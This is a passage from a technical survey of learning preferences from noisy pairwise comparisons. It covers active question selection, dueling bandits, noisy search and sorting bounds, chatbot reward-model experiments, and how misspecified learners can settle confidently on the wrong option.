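A better explanation is that many different weights lead to the same path. When Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for the driving task, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. Selecting by information gain uses questions to distinguish weights that produce the same path. On the simple driving task, it ended with more accurate weights but no better paths.

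Even in new traffic situations, where accurate weights might matter more, the error in the original path predicted performance much better than the error in the weights did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.28. With the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance, since a route that avoids one area gives little information about how the user feels about another.

All the users were simulated, so the comparison did not test whether people find these questions easier. It did mildly test robustness, because the regret learner assumed that users are right 85% of the time on every pair, while the simulated users' error rate depended on how similar the paths were.

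### D-optimal design on chatbot comparisons

Zhao and Jun tested their rule against five others on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, collected by the AI company Anthropic. A small language model turned each reply into a list of numbers, and the learner fitted one weight to each number. The learner chose 50 pairs at a time, received the recorded answers, and updated the weights. Zhao and Jun then measured how often the learner predicted the recorded answer on pairs it had not seen, averaging over 50 runs.

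D-optimal design did well early on and then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's rule, which was ahead throughout. Their rule scores pairs by both the margins of error, which are large at first and dominate the score, and the estimated differences, which matter more later. They attribute the stall in D-optimal design to its not using the answers it collects, but the formula they give does use them, though only through p(1 − p). The formula has no term for whether the sign of a difference is already clear, so D-optimal design can keep refining differences whose sign is no longer in doubt.

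The test can't show how the policies cope with wrong answers, because each pair in the dataset has only one recorded answer, which may be wrong. A learner that asks about the same pair again gets the same answer, and the final score measures agreement with other recorded answers of the same quality. Zhao and Jun also had the trained reward models pick the best of eight new replies to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule did better than all five others, though its lead over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the differences were within the margin of error.

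Uncertainty sampling can perform badly when it focuses on near-ties, as a test on artificial data shows. The test had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, on which a rater would pick the better option only 51–52% of the time. The hard pairs also differed very little from each other in their features, so answers about them revealed almost nothing about the easy ones. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, and even after 20,000 answers it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

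### Starting from an unreliable rater's answers

Many projects begin with a file of old comparisons from raters of uneven quality, and can afford only a few new ones. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, propose a method for this situation, posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL). It describes a rater by two numbers. One is β, the familiar noise scale, which is low for a rater who chooses carelessly. The other, λ, says how well the rater knows the true weights θ. The rater works from a personal version of them,

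$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{\lambda^2} I\right)$$

and gives Bradley–Terry answers based on ϑ. If the true weight of a feature is 1, a rater with λ = 1 has a 16% chance of getting its sign wrong, and a rater with λ = 2 a 2% chance.

A low β produces random errors, whereas a low λ produces systematic ones because the rater uses the same mistaken weights every time. With unlimited answers from one such rater, the learner could work out the rater's weights ϑ, but unless it knew something about the true weights θ beforehand, its uncertainty about each of them would still have a standard deviation of 1/λ. A learner that knows λ avoids overconfidence by accounting for this.

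PSPL first computes a posterior from the old comparisons. It then repeats a version of double Thompson sampling, in which it draws two hypotheses, works out the best course of action under each, carries out both, and gets a judgment of which went better. Finally, it adopts the best course under the most probable hypothesis. Agnihotri and colleagues judge it by simple regret, the value lost through the final choice alone, because the quality of the options shown along the way matters little when there are few new comparisons. They prefer posterior sampling to optimistic methods because it usually performs better in practice, and because the optimistic method they compare it with needs a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

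In two small simulated control tasks, PSPL had lower regret when the old comparisons came from a more competent rater. Having more old comparisons also helped, even when the rater was mediocre. PSPL also beat two earlier methods, but its choice of questions may have had little to do with that. The optimistic method received none of the old data. Novoseller's dueling posterior sampling started from the old data and also draws two hypotheses for each comparison, so the way PSPL weights answers probably accounts for much of the difference. In the tests against these methods, the rater's personal weights were also within about 0.02 of the true ones (λ = 50), which is close to ideal in that respect.

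In practice someone has to estimate β and λ. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that PSPL did worse as its assumed values got further from the true ones, but still beat the earlier methods. The true λ was 1,000, meaning the rater was knowledgeable, so the results are weaker evidence of how PSPL performs when it trusts a badly informed rater.

### When active choice does no better than random

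In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) doubt that active learning works reliably for moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier research suggests that people's moral preferences shift as they answer, follow rules that the learner doesn't consider, and vary from moment to moment. The researchers simulated each of these problems in sessions of up to 50 comparisons, and compared choosing pairs at random with two active policies, uncertainty sampling and information gain.

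In one set of simulations, the rater's preferences changed partway through. With five features, information gain recovered well, overtaking random choice within about 20 questions even after a complete change of preferences. With ten features and a late change, both active policies did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. They were choosing questions to refine an estimate that was now out of date, because it still relied on answers from before the change. Those answers also affected the estimate under random choice, but not which question was asked next.

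In another case, the learner assumed that the rater adds up weighted features, but the rater followed a short series of if–then rules, and active choice had little or no advantage. The same happened when the rater relied on many features that the learner couldn't see. A question chosen to distinguish between the learner's hypotheses may not help it learn about a rater who fits none of them.

The noise simulations come closest to the contrast between A–B and A–C. Keswani and colleagues first added random noise to the difference in value between the two options, so mistakes mostly affected close pairs. Information gain kept its advantage over random choice even when the noise was heavy. Uncertainty sampling was better than random choice when there was little noise and about the same when there was a lot, as one would expect if it was mostly selecting near-ties.

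When the rater's weights varied slightly from question to question, the advantage of both active policies disappeared at almost every noise level, probably because this kind of noise grows with the difference between the options. If two patients differ twice as much on every feature, the difference in value doubles, but so does the effect of a random shift in the weights. The error rate stays the same, so the learner can no longer get more reliable answers by asking about bigger differences.

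How much this matters for real people depends on how large such changes are, which the simulations can't measure. In a kidney-allocation study that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and the weights that best fitted their answers varied noticeably from day to day for many participants. A learner can partly guard against this by mixing in random pairs, or by counting old answers less when there is reason to expect a change.

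### Easy questions and informative ones

People answer easy questions more reliably, which is a reason to ask about pairs that differ a lot, but *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) argues that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences. Its learner observes decisions instead of asking questions. For example, it might watch someone decide whether to quarantine travellers who may have a dangerous disease. The best rule is to quarantine anyone whose probability of infection is at least c, where c is high for someone who cares a lot about the freedom of healthy travellers and low for someone who cares more about stopping the disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about c. The learner can locate c only from decisions about travellers whose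 probability of infection is close to it.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can find c to within ϵ, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If infection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is certain one way or the other, no number of decisions is enough.

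However, their decision maker always gives the same answer in the same case, because any misreading of the evidence is also consistent. Real people are least consistent in close cases. In the kidney study, participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on some of the repeated comparisons, and more often on those they found difficult.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the learner's uncertainty from the difficulty of the question for the rater. Suppose an official quarantines a traveller whose infection probability is q with probability σ(10(q − c)), where σ is the logistic function and c is the official's threshold. At first the learner thinks c is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Asking about a traveller with q = 0.5 then gives 0.72 bits of information. The question is also easy, because q is far from the official's real threshold, and the answer is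 right 95% of the time. Later the learner has narrowed c down to 0.45 or 0.55. The same question is now hard, so the official's answer points to the right threshold only 62% of the time and gives 0.044 bits. A question about a traveller with q = 0.9 would be easier, since the official would answer it the same way at least 97% of the time, but it would give only 0.003 bits.

So early on, the learner can ask questions that are both easy and informative. Once it has learned the broad outlines, it has to choose between the two, and under this answer model the hard question is still more informative than ten easy ones. But if no decision depends on whether c is 0.45 or 0.55, the learner can stop asking. Choosing pairs by maximum regret has a similar effect, because it drops pairs where a mistake would matter little.

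Merker and colleagues consider a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the person neglected some feature, such as how close a coffee cup comes to a bystander. Their program detects the neglected features and discards what it had inferred about them, but keeps what it learned about the others. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features. In simulations, the behaviour it learned scored 13% higher after five questions than with ordinary information gain. Aiming questions at the neglected features without first discarding the misleading inferences worked less well.

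The program can also name the feature for which its estimate is uncertain. In a study with 12 participants, naming the feature made the comparisons easier, reduced the reported workload and improved what the program learned. The researchers had told participants what the robot should care about and given the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study shows the benefit when that list is right. Naming a feature also changes what the answer means. An answer based only on the distance to the bystander gives no information about how to trade that distance off against keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of such answers peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all.

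## When random errors only slow the learner down

A learner can recover from any number of random errors if four conditions hold:

1. Errors are independent, so a wrong answer to one question makes a wrong answer to another no more likely.
2. On every question the learner asks, the rater is right more often than not, by at least some fixed margin.
3. The truth is among the learner's hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero.
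4. The learner keeps asking questions on which the truth and its rivals predict different answers.

Suppose a learner has a finite number of hypotheses and assumes a constant error rate below one half, which need not be the real rate. Whenever the true hypothesis and a rival predict different answers, the answer given shifts the odds between them by a fixed factor. More than half of these shifts favor the true hypothesis, so in the long run its lead over the rival grows without limit. The same holds for every other rival, so the probability of the true hypothesis goes to 1. The learner can ignore rivals that agree with the true hypothesis about which option is best.

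This argument doesn't cover a learner that uses Bradley–Terry, which weights some answers more than others. For this learner, the true hypothesis has to describe how the rater answers as well as how good the options are.

If any one of the conditions doesn't hold, the learner can fail. Suppose a rater misreads the same 20% of pairs every time. After ten answers about one of these pairs, a learner that assumes independent errors at that rate puts the odds at about a million to one that the worse option is better. Sorting has the same problem. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) points out that if a learner can compare each pair only once, no method can reliably put a long list in exactly the right order, however low the error rate.

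Errors also do more harm if someone chooses which answers are wrong. Suppose a rater says equally often that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each contradict one third of these answers. If the learner knows only that up to a third of the answers are false, any of the three options could be the best. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017) cites a proof that a search can't succeed against an adversary who may falsify a third or more of the answers. With independent errors, the limit is one half.

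Being right on average isn't enough either. Suppose A is the best option and B the runner-up. A rater might be right about 95% of all pairs but prefer A to B only 45% of the time. More answers about that pair then make the learner more confident that B is better.

If a learner gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero, no answers can raise it. For example, an exoskeleton program that assumes comfort either rises or falls steadily with step length will settle on one end of the range, 8 or 18 centimetres, even for a user who prefers 13. Answers comparing C with D, however many there are, also can't change the odds between two hypotheses that differ only on whether A beats B.

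### How fast two options separate

For two options, the speed follows from the odds rule. If the learner knows the error rate ε, each right answer adds ln((1 − ε)/ε) to the log-odds of the truth, and each wrong answer subtracts the same amount. The average gain per answer is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = (1-2\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

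A learner that starts at even odds and wants 99 to 1 has to gain ln 99, or about 4.6. At the average rate, this takes about 6 answers at ε = 0.2, 57 at 0.4 and 229 at 0.45. In practice the learner stops when one option leads by a whole number of answers, and Gu and Xu prove that it then needs at most that lead divided by 1 − 2ε, on average:

| Error rate | Average gain per answer | Answers at that rate | Lead needed to stop | Upper limit on the average |
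|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 5.5 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 40% | 0.081 | 57 | 12 | 60 |
| 45% | 0.020 | 229 | 23 | 230 |

When the error rate is close to one half, the gain is about 8g², where g is the distance between the error rate and one half. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/g².

At an error rate of 40%, the number of answers in a run varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 36, and a run can end after 12 answers. If the learner has only 30 answers and goes with the majority, it is right about 86% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this error rate means the two options differ in value by 0.4, so the learner can't reliably tell which of two such options is better from a short session.

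### Searching an ordered list

With more options, the number of questions depends on how much the learner can infer about the other options from an answer about one. It can infer the most when the options have a known order. For example, an assistive device might have a dial with 1,024 settings, and its user might try a setting and report whether the ideal one is higher or lower. If the user never makes a mistake, the learner can halve the range each time and needs ten questions.

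If the user sometimes errs, the learner keeps a probability for every setting and tries the one with half the total probability on either side. With an error rate of p, the expected information gain from each answer is then

$$I(p) = 1 - H(p)$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the noise. At p = 0.2, the gain is 0.278 bits. Picking out one of 1,024 settings takes 10 bits, or about 36 answers. Confirming the result takes more. Gu and Xu show that the best possible average for n positions and a failure probability of δ is about

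$$(1-\delta)\,\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The second part is the number of comparisons needed to check the answer against its neighbors on both sides. Each check is a two-option problem like the one above. With 1,024 settings and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 36 + 11 = 47 comparisons at p = 0.2, 24 at p = 0.1, and 454 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.2, doubling the number of settings adds fewer than four comparisons, and cutting the chance of failure to 0.1% adds about six.

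The formula leaves out terms that become negligible only for very long lists, so 47 is a rough guide. Gu and Xu describe an older algorithm whose bound on the average number of questions leaves out no terms, and for this example that bound is 67. Repeating each question until one answer leads by five would take about 83.

Proofs about such searches are easy to get wrong because the learner's questions depend on earlier answers. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found such a flaw in an earlier proof, which treated the errors on questions about positions beyond the target as independent. But a wrong answer changes where the learner looks next, so the errors help determine which questions are in that group. As a simpler example, suppose a learner asks about a pair until it gets a wrong answer and then moves on. Each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, independently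 of the others, yet the last answer about that pair is always wrong. Dereniowski and colleagues avoid this mistake and prove new bounds with the same leading term, log₂ n divided by I(p).

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues extend the search from options on a line to options in a network, where the user responds to an option by pointing to a neighbor that is closer to the ideal. The leading term is again the same. In their model, errors occur independently at random, but an adversary chooses each wrong answer, so it can be as misleading as possible.

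### Errors that increase near the target

A constant error rate is unrealistic for the user with the dial. People can tell when a setting is far too high, but near the ideal one their answers are close to a coin toss. Their chance of answering correctly then no longer exceeds one half by a fixed margin, so finding the exact setting could take an unlimited number of questions.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, get around this by accepting a less exact result. They assume that the probability of the answer "too high" rises along the dial, and look for a setting where that probability is within a chosen margin of one half. Their program keeps trying the middle of its posterior, which it updates as if the error rate were always one half minus the margin. If many settings are nearly tied, no single one builds up a high probability, but a good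 part of the program's tries are then at settings that are good enough. It therefore takes an evenly spaced sample of the settings it has tried and runs a smaller search among those.

With a margin of 0.1, the leading term for 1,024 settings is 344 questions. In simulations with a billion positions, a binary search that repeats each question needed 2.3 times as many questions as the program. Gretta and Price also warn against judging algorithms by growth rates alone. They estimate that the better of two earlier algorithms needs fewer questions than plain repetition only on lists with more than 10^(10^11) entries, even though the number of questions grows more slowly with list length for both algorithms.

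### Options with no order

If the learner knows of no connection between the options, comparing two of them reveals nothing about the rest, so it has to try every option at least once. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how many comparisons the learner then needs to identify the best option with probability 1 − δ, assuming only that one option beats each of the others more than half the time.

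The direct approach is to show that this option beats every rival. If it beats rival i with probability ½ + Δᵢ, the number of comparisons is of the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\delta}\,\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

A single near-tie can make up most of this sum. If A beats B only 51% of the time, B alone contributes 10,000. But if C beats B 80% of the time, the learner can rule B out by showing that it loses to C, because no option beats the best one more than half the time. That comparison contributes only about 11, and the learner never has to settle whether A beats B.

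But the learner first has to find an opponent that beats B soundly. Saad and colleagues therefore divide the comparisons into exploring, to find strong opponents, and certifying, to confirm the results. Suppose there are 100 options, a 1% chance of failure and a best option that wins 55% of its comparisons. If each inferior option has ten opponents that beat it 80% of the time, exploring takes about 11,500 comparisons and certifying about 5,100, compared with 182,000 for the direct approach (ignoring constants and some logarithms). Saad and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off in general.

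Under Bradley–Terry this gains nothing, because the best option is always the one most likely to beat each rival. The saving depends on matchups that a single scale of value can't describe, which might arise when raters weigh different features on different pairs.

Some methods need few comparisons on average but many more in the unluckiest fraction δ of runs. Saad and colleagues show that these two counts can differ by a factor as large as the number of options. In simulations with up to 900 options, their method generally needed fewer comparisons than two earlier ones. But they scaled down the cautious constants from the theory for all three methods, so the simulations did not test the exact stopping rules that the proofs cover.

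### Limits on total regret

Other results bound the learner's total regret. For dueling bandits with K options, the typical bound grows as K log T, where T is the number of comparisons. Log T grows much more slowly than T, only doubling between a thousand comparisons and a million, so the average regret per comparison goes to zero.

A near-tie raises regret much less than it raises the number of comparisons needed to be sure which option is better. If the best option beats a rival by a margin of Δ, the number of comparisons grows as 1/Δ², but each one adds only Δ/2 to the regret, so the total regret grows as 1/Δ. A pair that splits 51 to 49 therefore causes only about ten times the regret of one that splits 60 to 40. Some older bounds nevertheless grow as 1/Δ² for the smallest Δ among the rivals. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* reports the first bound that avoids this without growing with the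 square of K.

The result also depends on what counts as a loss. Under strong regret, a comparison adds no loss only if both options shown are the best one. Under weak regret, it adds no loss if either of them is, which suits a system that shows two options and lets the user take the better one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method called Winner Stays, in which the winner of each comparison faces the next option. Its expected weak regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. A variant designed for strong regret has a bound that grows as K² + K log T, where K is the number of options and T is the number of comparisons.

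All these bounds assume that one option beats every other, but the pizza groups showed that there may be no such option. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) instead use a Copeland winner, an option that beats the most other options. At least one always exists, and they prove a bound of order K log T for this case too. In the pizza example, each topping beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners and the learner may pick any of them.

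The simulations in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) suggest that making a new random draw to choose the second option reduces regret further. On one dataset, a method that explores first and then commits also did well, because one option beat nearly all the others almost every time. Saad and colleagues' method searches for strong opponents like this one.

### Smooth functions and sequences of actions

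Bounds that grow with K are useless for a continuous range of options, such as all possible step lengths. Preference-based Bayesian optimization instead assumes that similar options have similar values, as the exoskeleton program did. The maximum information gain, Γ(T), measures the most that T comparisons could reveal about the value function. It grows slowly if the function is very smooth and faster if it is rough.

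Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove that regret grows no faster than √(Γ(T)·T), ignoring logarithms. They assume that the answers follow Bradley–Terry, that the learner knows the right measure of similarity between options (the kernel), and that the value function isn't too irregular. The table compares this with two earlier bounds for T = 10,000 and Γ(T) = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms:

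| Method | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB (2024) | Γκ²√T | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| POP-BO (2024) | (ΓT)^(3/4) | 5,600 |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(ΓT) | 316 |

Under the definition Kayal and colleagues use, a learner can lose at most 0.5 per comparison, or 5,000 in total, so the two earlier bounds give no useful limit in this example. The constant κ measures how little the rater's answers change with value when the two options are as unequal as possible. If values range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000, because the rater almost always picks the better option whether the two differ by 9 or by 10. Kayal and colleagues remove κ from the leading term of their bound by having the learner discard poor options, so that it soon compares only options of similar value.

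Kayal and colleagues' program works in rounds. With 10,000 comparisons in total, the first three rounds use 100, 1,000 and about 3,200. In each round, the program picks the pairs it is most uncertain about, then removes every option that is very unlikely to be the best. The choice of pairs within a round doesn't depend on that round's answers, so the program avoids the problem that Dereniowski and colleagues found, and Kayal and colleagues can prove tighter margins of error. The best option survives with high probability if the answers follow the model, but otherwise the program may remove it permanently.

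In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues, who developed POP-BO, had proved a bound that was worse than the usual one for numerical scores by a factor of about T^(1/4). They thought this was reasonable because a comparison contains less information than a score. Kayal and colleagues show that the extra factor isn't necessary. For very smooth functions, their method needs about 1/ϵ² comparisons to find an option that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ϵ, the same order as with scores. The constant may still be larger, and rougher functions need more comparisons. With four parameters and a commonly used kernel for moderately smooth functions (a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5), halving ϵ takes about twelve times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed for very smooth functions.

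Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study problems in which each option is a policy, a rule for choosing a whole sequence of actions. They prove that the regret of Thompson sampling after T comparisons grows as √T, so halving the average loss takes four times as many comparisons. Their bound averages over true value functions drawn from the learner's prior, so it limits the expected loss over many users who fit the prior, not the loss for any particular user. They also assume that the set of candidate functions contains the true one and that the learner knows the formula linking values to answers.

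Their bound increases with a power of κ. They give κ as 2 for Bradley–Terry, but that can't be right, because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 1/4, so κ is at least 4. If the rewards of two sequences can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000, as in Kayal and colleagues' example. The bound still grows as √T, but it could be far too high to be informative for a realistic number of comparisons.

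### Low regret and certainty

A learner can have low regret while it is still unsure which option is best. It can also be nearly sure and still have high regret. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and the learner stops comparing them once the odds that one is better reach 99 to 1. This takes 59 comparisons on average, and each adds 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 3. From then on, the learner shows only the option it picked. There is a 0.8% chance that it picked B, in which case every later comparison adds 0.1. Over a million comparisons, this possibility adds about 765 to the expected regret.

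If the learner waits for a lead of 35 answers instead of 12, it needs about 175 comparisons, but its expected regret over a million comparisons is only about 9. For a session of 1,000 comparisons, the shorter test is better, with an expected regret of just under 4. The right level of certainty therefore depends on how long the learner will use its choice. The bounds contain log T because the chance of error must shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep the expected regret from a wrong choice constant, and that requires a lead proportional to log T.

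In the opposite case, a near-tie, suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time. A learner that shows only B then loses 0.001 per comparison, or 1 over a thousand. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 that A is better would take about 570,000 answers. Those answers would be wasted on a user who only wants a comfortable gait, but someone who has to report which option is better would need them.

Xu and colleagues found the same difference between methods in 30 simulated searches of about 40 comparisons each. A competing method, qEUBO, ended with a slightly better option than their method but had more than 2.5 times the total regret. The results also depended on how the learner picked its final option. The rule for which Xu and colleagues prove convergence selects an option from the comparisons where the learner was least uncertain. When they instead chose the peak of the curve that best fitted the answers, their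 method found a good option faster than qEUBO, without any change to the questions it asked.

Another competitor got stuck at options that were better than their neighbors but not the best overall. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method's requirement that every value function it sampled agree with all past answers. The errors were random and the raters were right more often than not, but after one wrong answer the method could no longer sample the true function.

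### Flipping answers in an air-traffic model

In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) tested how set rates of random error affect a learner. They wanted to simulate air taxi landings but had no flight data because the vehicles weren't yet in service. Instead, an expert compares two sets of simulated landings and picks the one that looks more realistic. From these choices, their program learns three weights, which penalize acceleration, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and speed near the ground.

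For the test, a simulated expert answered according to known weights. Katz and colleagues then reversed each answer with probability ε and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, averaging over five runs. They tried two ways of choosing questions, with similar results:

| Error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Close to the true weights after about 40 questions |
| 10% | Barely any worse |
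| 20% | Noticeably slower, but still close after about 40 questions |
| 30% | No longer approaches the true weights |

Forty questions would take an expert about 15 minutes. Katz and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to error rates below 20%. They consider their test harsh because real experts make most of their mistakes when the two options are similar, while their simulated expert was just as likely to be wrong when the options were very different.

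The failure at 30% seems to contradict the theory, since the errors were independent and 70% of the answers were right. The runs may have been too short. An answer carries 0.12 bits at an error rate of 30% and 0.28 bits at 20%, so if 40 questions are just enough at 20%, the learner would need more than 90 at 30%. Katz and colleagues' other results go up to 80 questions.

The learner's answer model may also be at fault. It assumes Bradley–Terry, but the reversed answers were equally common on all pairs. A learner can often allow for extra noise by shrinking all its estimated values, but this one couldn't because its weights had to add up to 1. None of its hypotheses described how the simulated expert answered, so it may have been converging on the wrong weights. Running the 30% test for several hundred questions, or giving the learner an answer model with a constant error rate, would help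 show which explanation is right.

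## When the learner settles on the wrong option

Suppose A is better than B, but B looks better, so raters choose B 60% of the time. The learner starts at even odds and assumes that raters err at random 20% of the time, so each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by four. After 100 answers that split 60 to 40, B has been chosen 20 more times than A, and the learner's odds that B is better are 4²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹² to 1.

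The expected information gain from one answer about this pair falls from 0.278 bits at the start to about a trillionth of a bit after 100 answers, so a learner that chooses questions by its own uncertainty stops asking about the pair.

Waiting for more certainty makes the learner more likely to pick B, the wrong option. A learner that stops at 95% confidence needs one option to lead by three answers, and it picks B 77% of the time. One that waits for 99.9% confidence needs a lead of five and picks B 88% of the time. If the errors were random, waiting longer would make the learner more accurate.

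Assuming a higher error rate doesn't help much either. At 40%, the odds for B after the same 100 answers are still about 3,300 to 1. The learner could instead estimate the error rate from the answers, but "B is better and raters are wrong 40% of the time" predicts exactly the same answers as "A is better and raters are wrong 60% of the time", so no number of answers about this pair can distinguish them. If the learner assumes that raters are right more often than not, it rules out the true explanation, which is that A is better and raters are usually wrong about this pair.

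Neither hypothesis fits the split well. If B were better and the error rate were 20%, B would win 60 or fewer of 100 comparisons only about four times in a million. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the hypothesis that B is better still fits far better than the hypothesis that A is better. The learner needs a separate check to notice that both fit badly.

### Errors that come back when the question does

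Many systematic errors recur when someone repeats the question, as with the rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies how much a learner can recover when repeating a question is useless. One example is a football league in which each pair of teams plays once. The learner has one answer for every pair of n options. Each answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ, and errors on different pairs are independent. The learner looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which is the most probable ranking if every answer has the same error rate.

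This ranking is almost never exactly right for a long list. Take two options that are neighbors in the true order. Every other option is either better than both or worse than both, so only the direct comparison between the two gives information about their order. If that answer is wrong, swapping the two in the true ranking makes it fit the answers better. At an error rate of 20%, a method with no other information about the best option and the runner-up has at most an 80% chance of ordering them correctly.

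For options further apart, the comparisons with those in between also count. Swapping two options that are d places apart reverses 2d − 1 pairs, and the swap fits better only if most of those answers are wrong:

| Places apart | Answers that bear on the swap | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 11 | 1.2% |
| 11 | 21 | 0.1% |

Because this chance falls so quickly with distance, Braverman and Mossel can prove that the best-fitting ranking puts every option within a constant times log n places of its true position, and that the average displacement doesn't grow with the length of the list. But the constant in the proof is so large that, at an error rate of 20%, the limit on displacement is smaller than the length of the list only for lists of more than about 70 million options. The table is a better guide for short lists, although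 it covers only one swap at a time.

The learner doesn't need an answer for every pair. Braverman and Mossel show that a number of comparisons proportional to n log n is enough for the same kind of guarantee, but their algorithm's running time grows as n to a power of the order of 1/γ⁴, which is impractical. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a faster algorithm that works with N comparisons drawn at random. With a constant error rate, its largest displacement is at most of the order of

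$$\frac{n^2}{N}\,\log n\,\log\log n$$

A learner with a tenth as many comparisons therefore has a limit ten times as large.

These results rely on errors that differ from pair to pair. Braverman and Mossel note that the errors don't have to be fully independent, as long as each answer is likely to be right whatever the other answers are. A shared bias violates even this weaker condition. Suppose three replies, A, C and B, are truly worth 2, 1 and 0, but raters also reward length, which adds 0 to A, 1.5 to C and 3 to B. The raters then score them 2, 2.5 and 3, and rank them in reverse order. Their answers contain no cycle, and comparing A and B by way of C gives the same wrong result as comparing them directly.

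Comparisons between replies of equal length wouldn't have this bias. If the learner assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, it can use such pairs to learn how much accuracy or clarity matters, and then apply those weights to A and B. But because length never varies within these pairs, someone has to find another way to settle whether a longer reply is worth anything in itself.

### The hypothesis closest to the truth

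The opening case is an example of a misspecified learner, one whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Neither of its two hypotheses gives B a 60% chance of winning. Statisticians have a general result about where such a learner ends up if it keeps receiving answers to the same mix of questions. The result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis Q predicts answers that really follow the probabilities P:

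$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{a} P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is zero if its predictions are exactly right and grows as they get worse. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends this to much richer models and shows that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

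In the opening case, the divergence is 0.382 for "A is better" and 0.105 for "B is better". Each answer therefore adds an average of 0.277, the difference between the two, to the log-odds of B. Over 100 answers this adds 27.7, which multiplies the odds of B by e^27.7, again about 10¹². As the theorem predicts, the learner moves to the hypothesis that best predicts what raters will choose, even if that hypothesis is wrong about which option is better.

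When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle down, as in an example Berk gives. The same can happen when A and B are equally good and raters split evenly, but the learner assumes that one of them wins 80% of the time. Its two hypotheses are then equally close, and the surplus of answers for one option drifts up and down at random. After 100 answers, there is a 76% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one option or the other. Given enough further answers, it will become just as sure of the opposite. Adding a hypothesis that the two options are equally good would prevent this.

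### When beliefs and questions sustain each other

A learner that chooses its own questions also influences which hypothesis is closest. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, weight the divergence by how often the learner has taken each action. If σ(x) is the share of its questions that were of type x, the divergence of a hypothesis θ is

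$$K(\theta,\sigma) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\,D\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

They prove that the learner's beliefs settle on hypotheses that nearly minimize this quantity, given the questions asked so far. Those beliefs determine the next questions, which change σ and may therefore change which hypothesis is closest.

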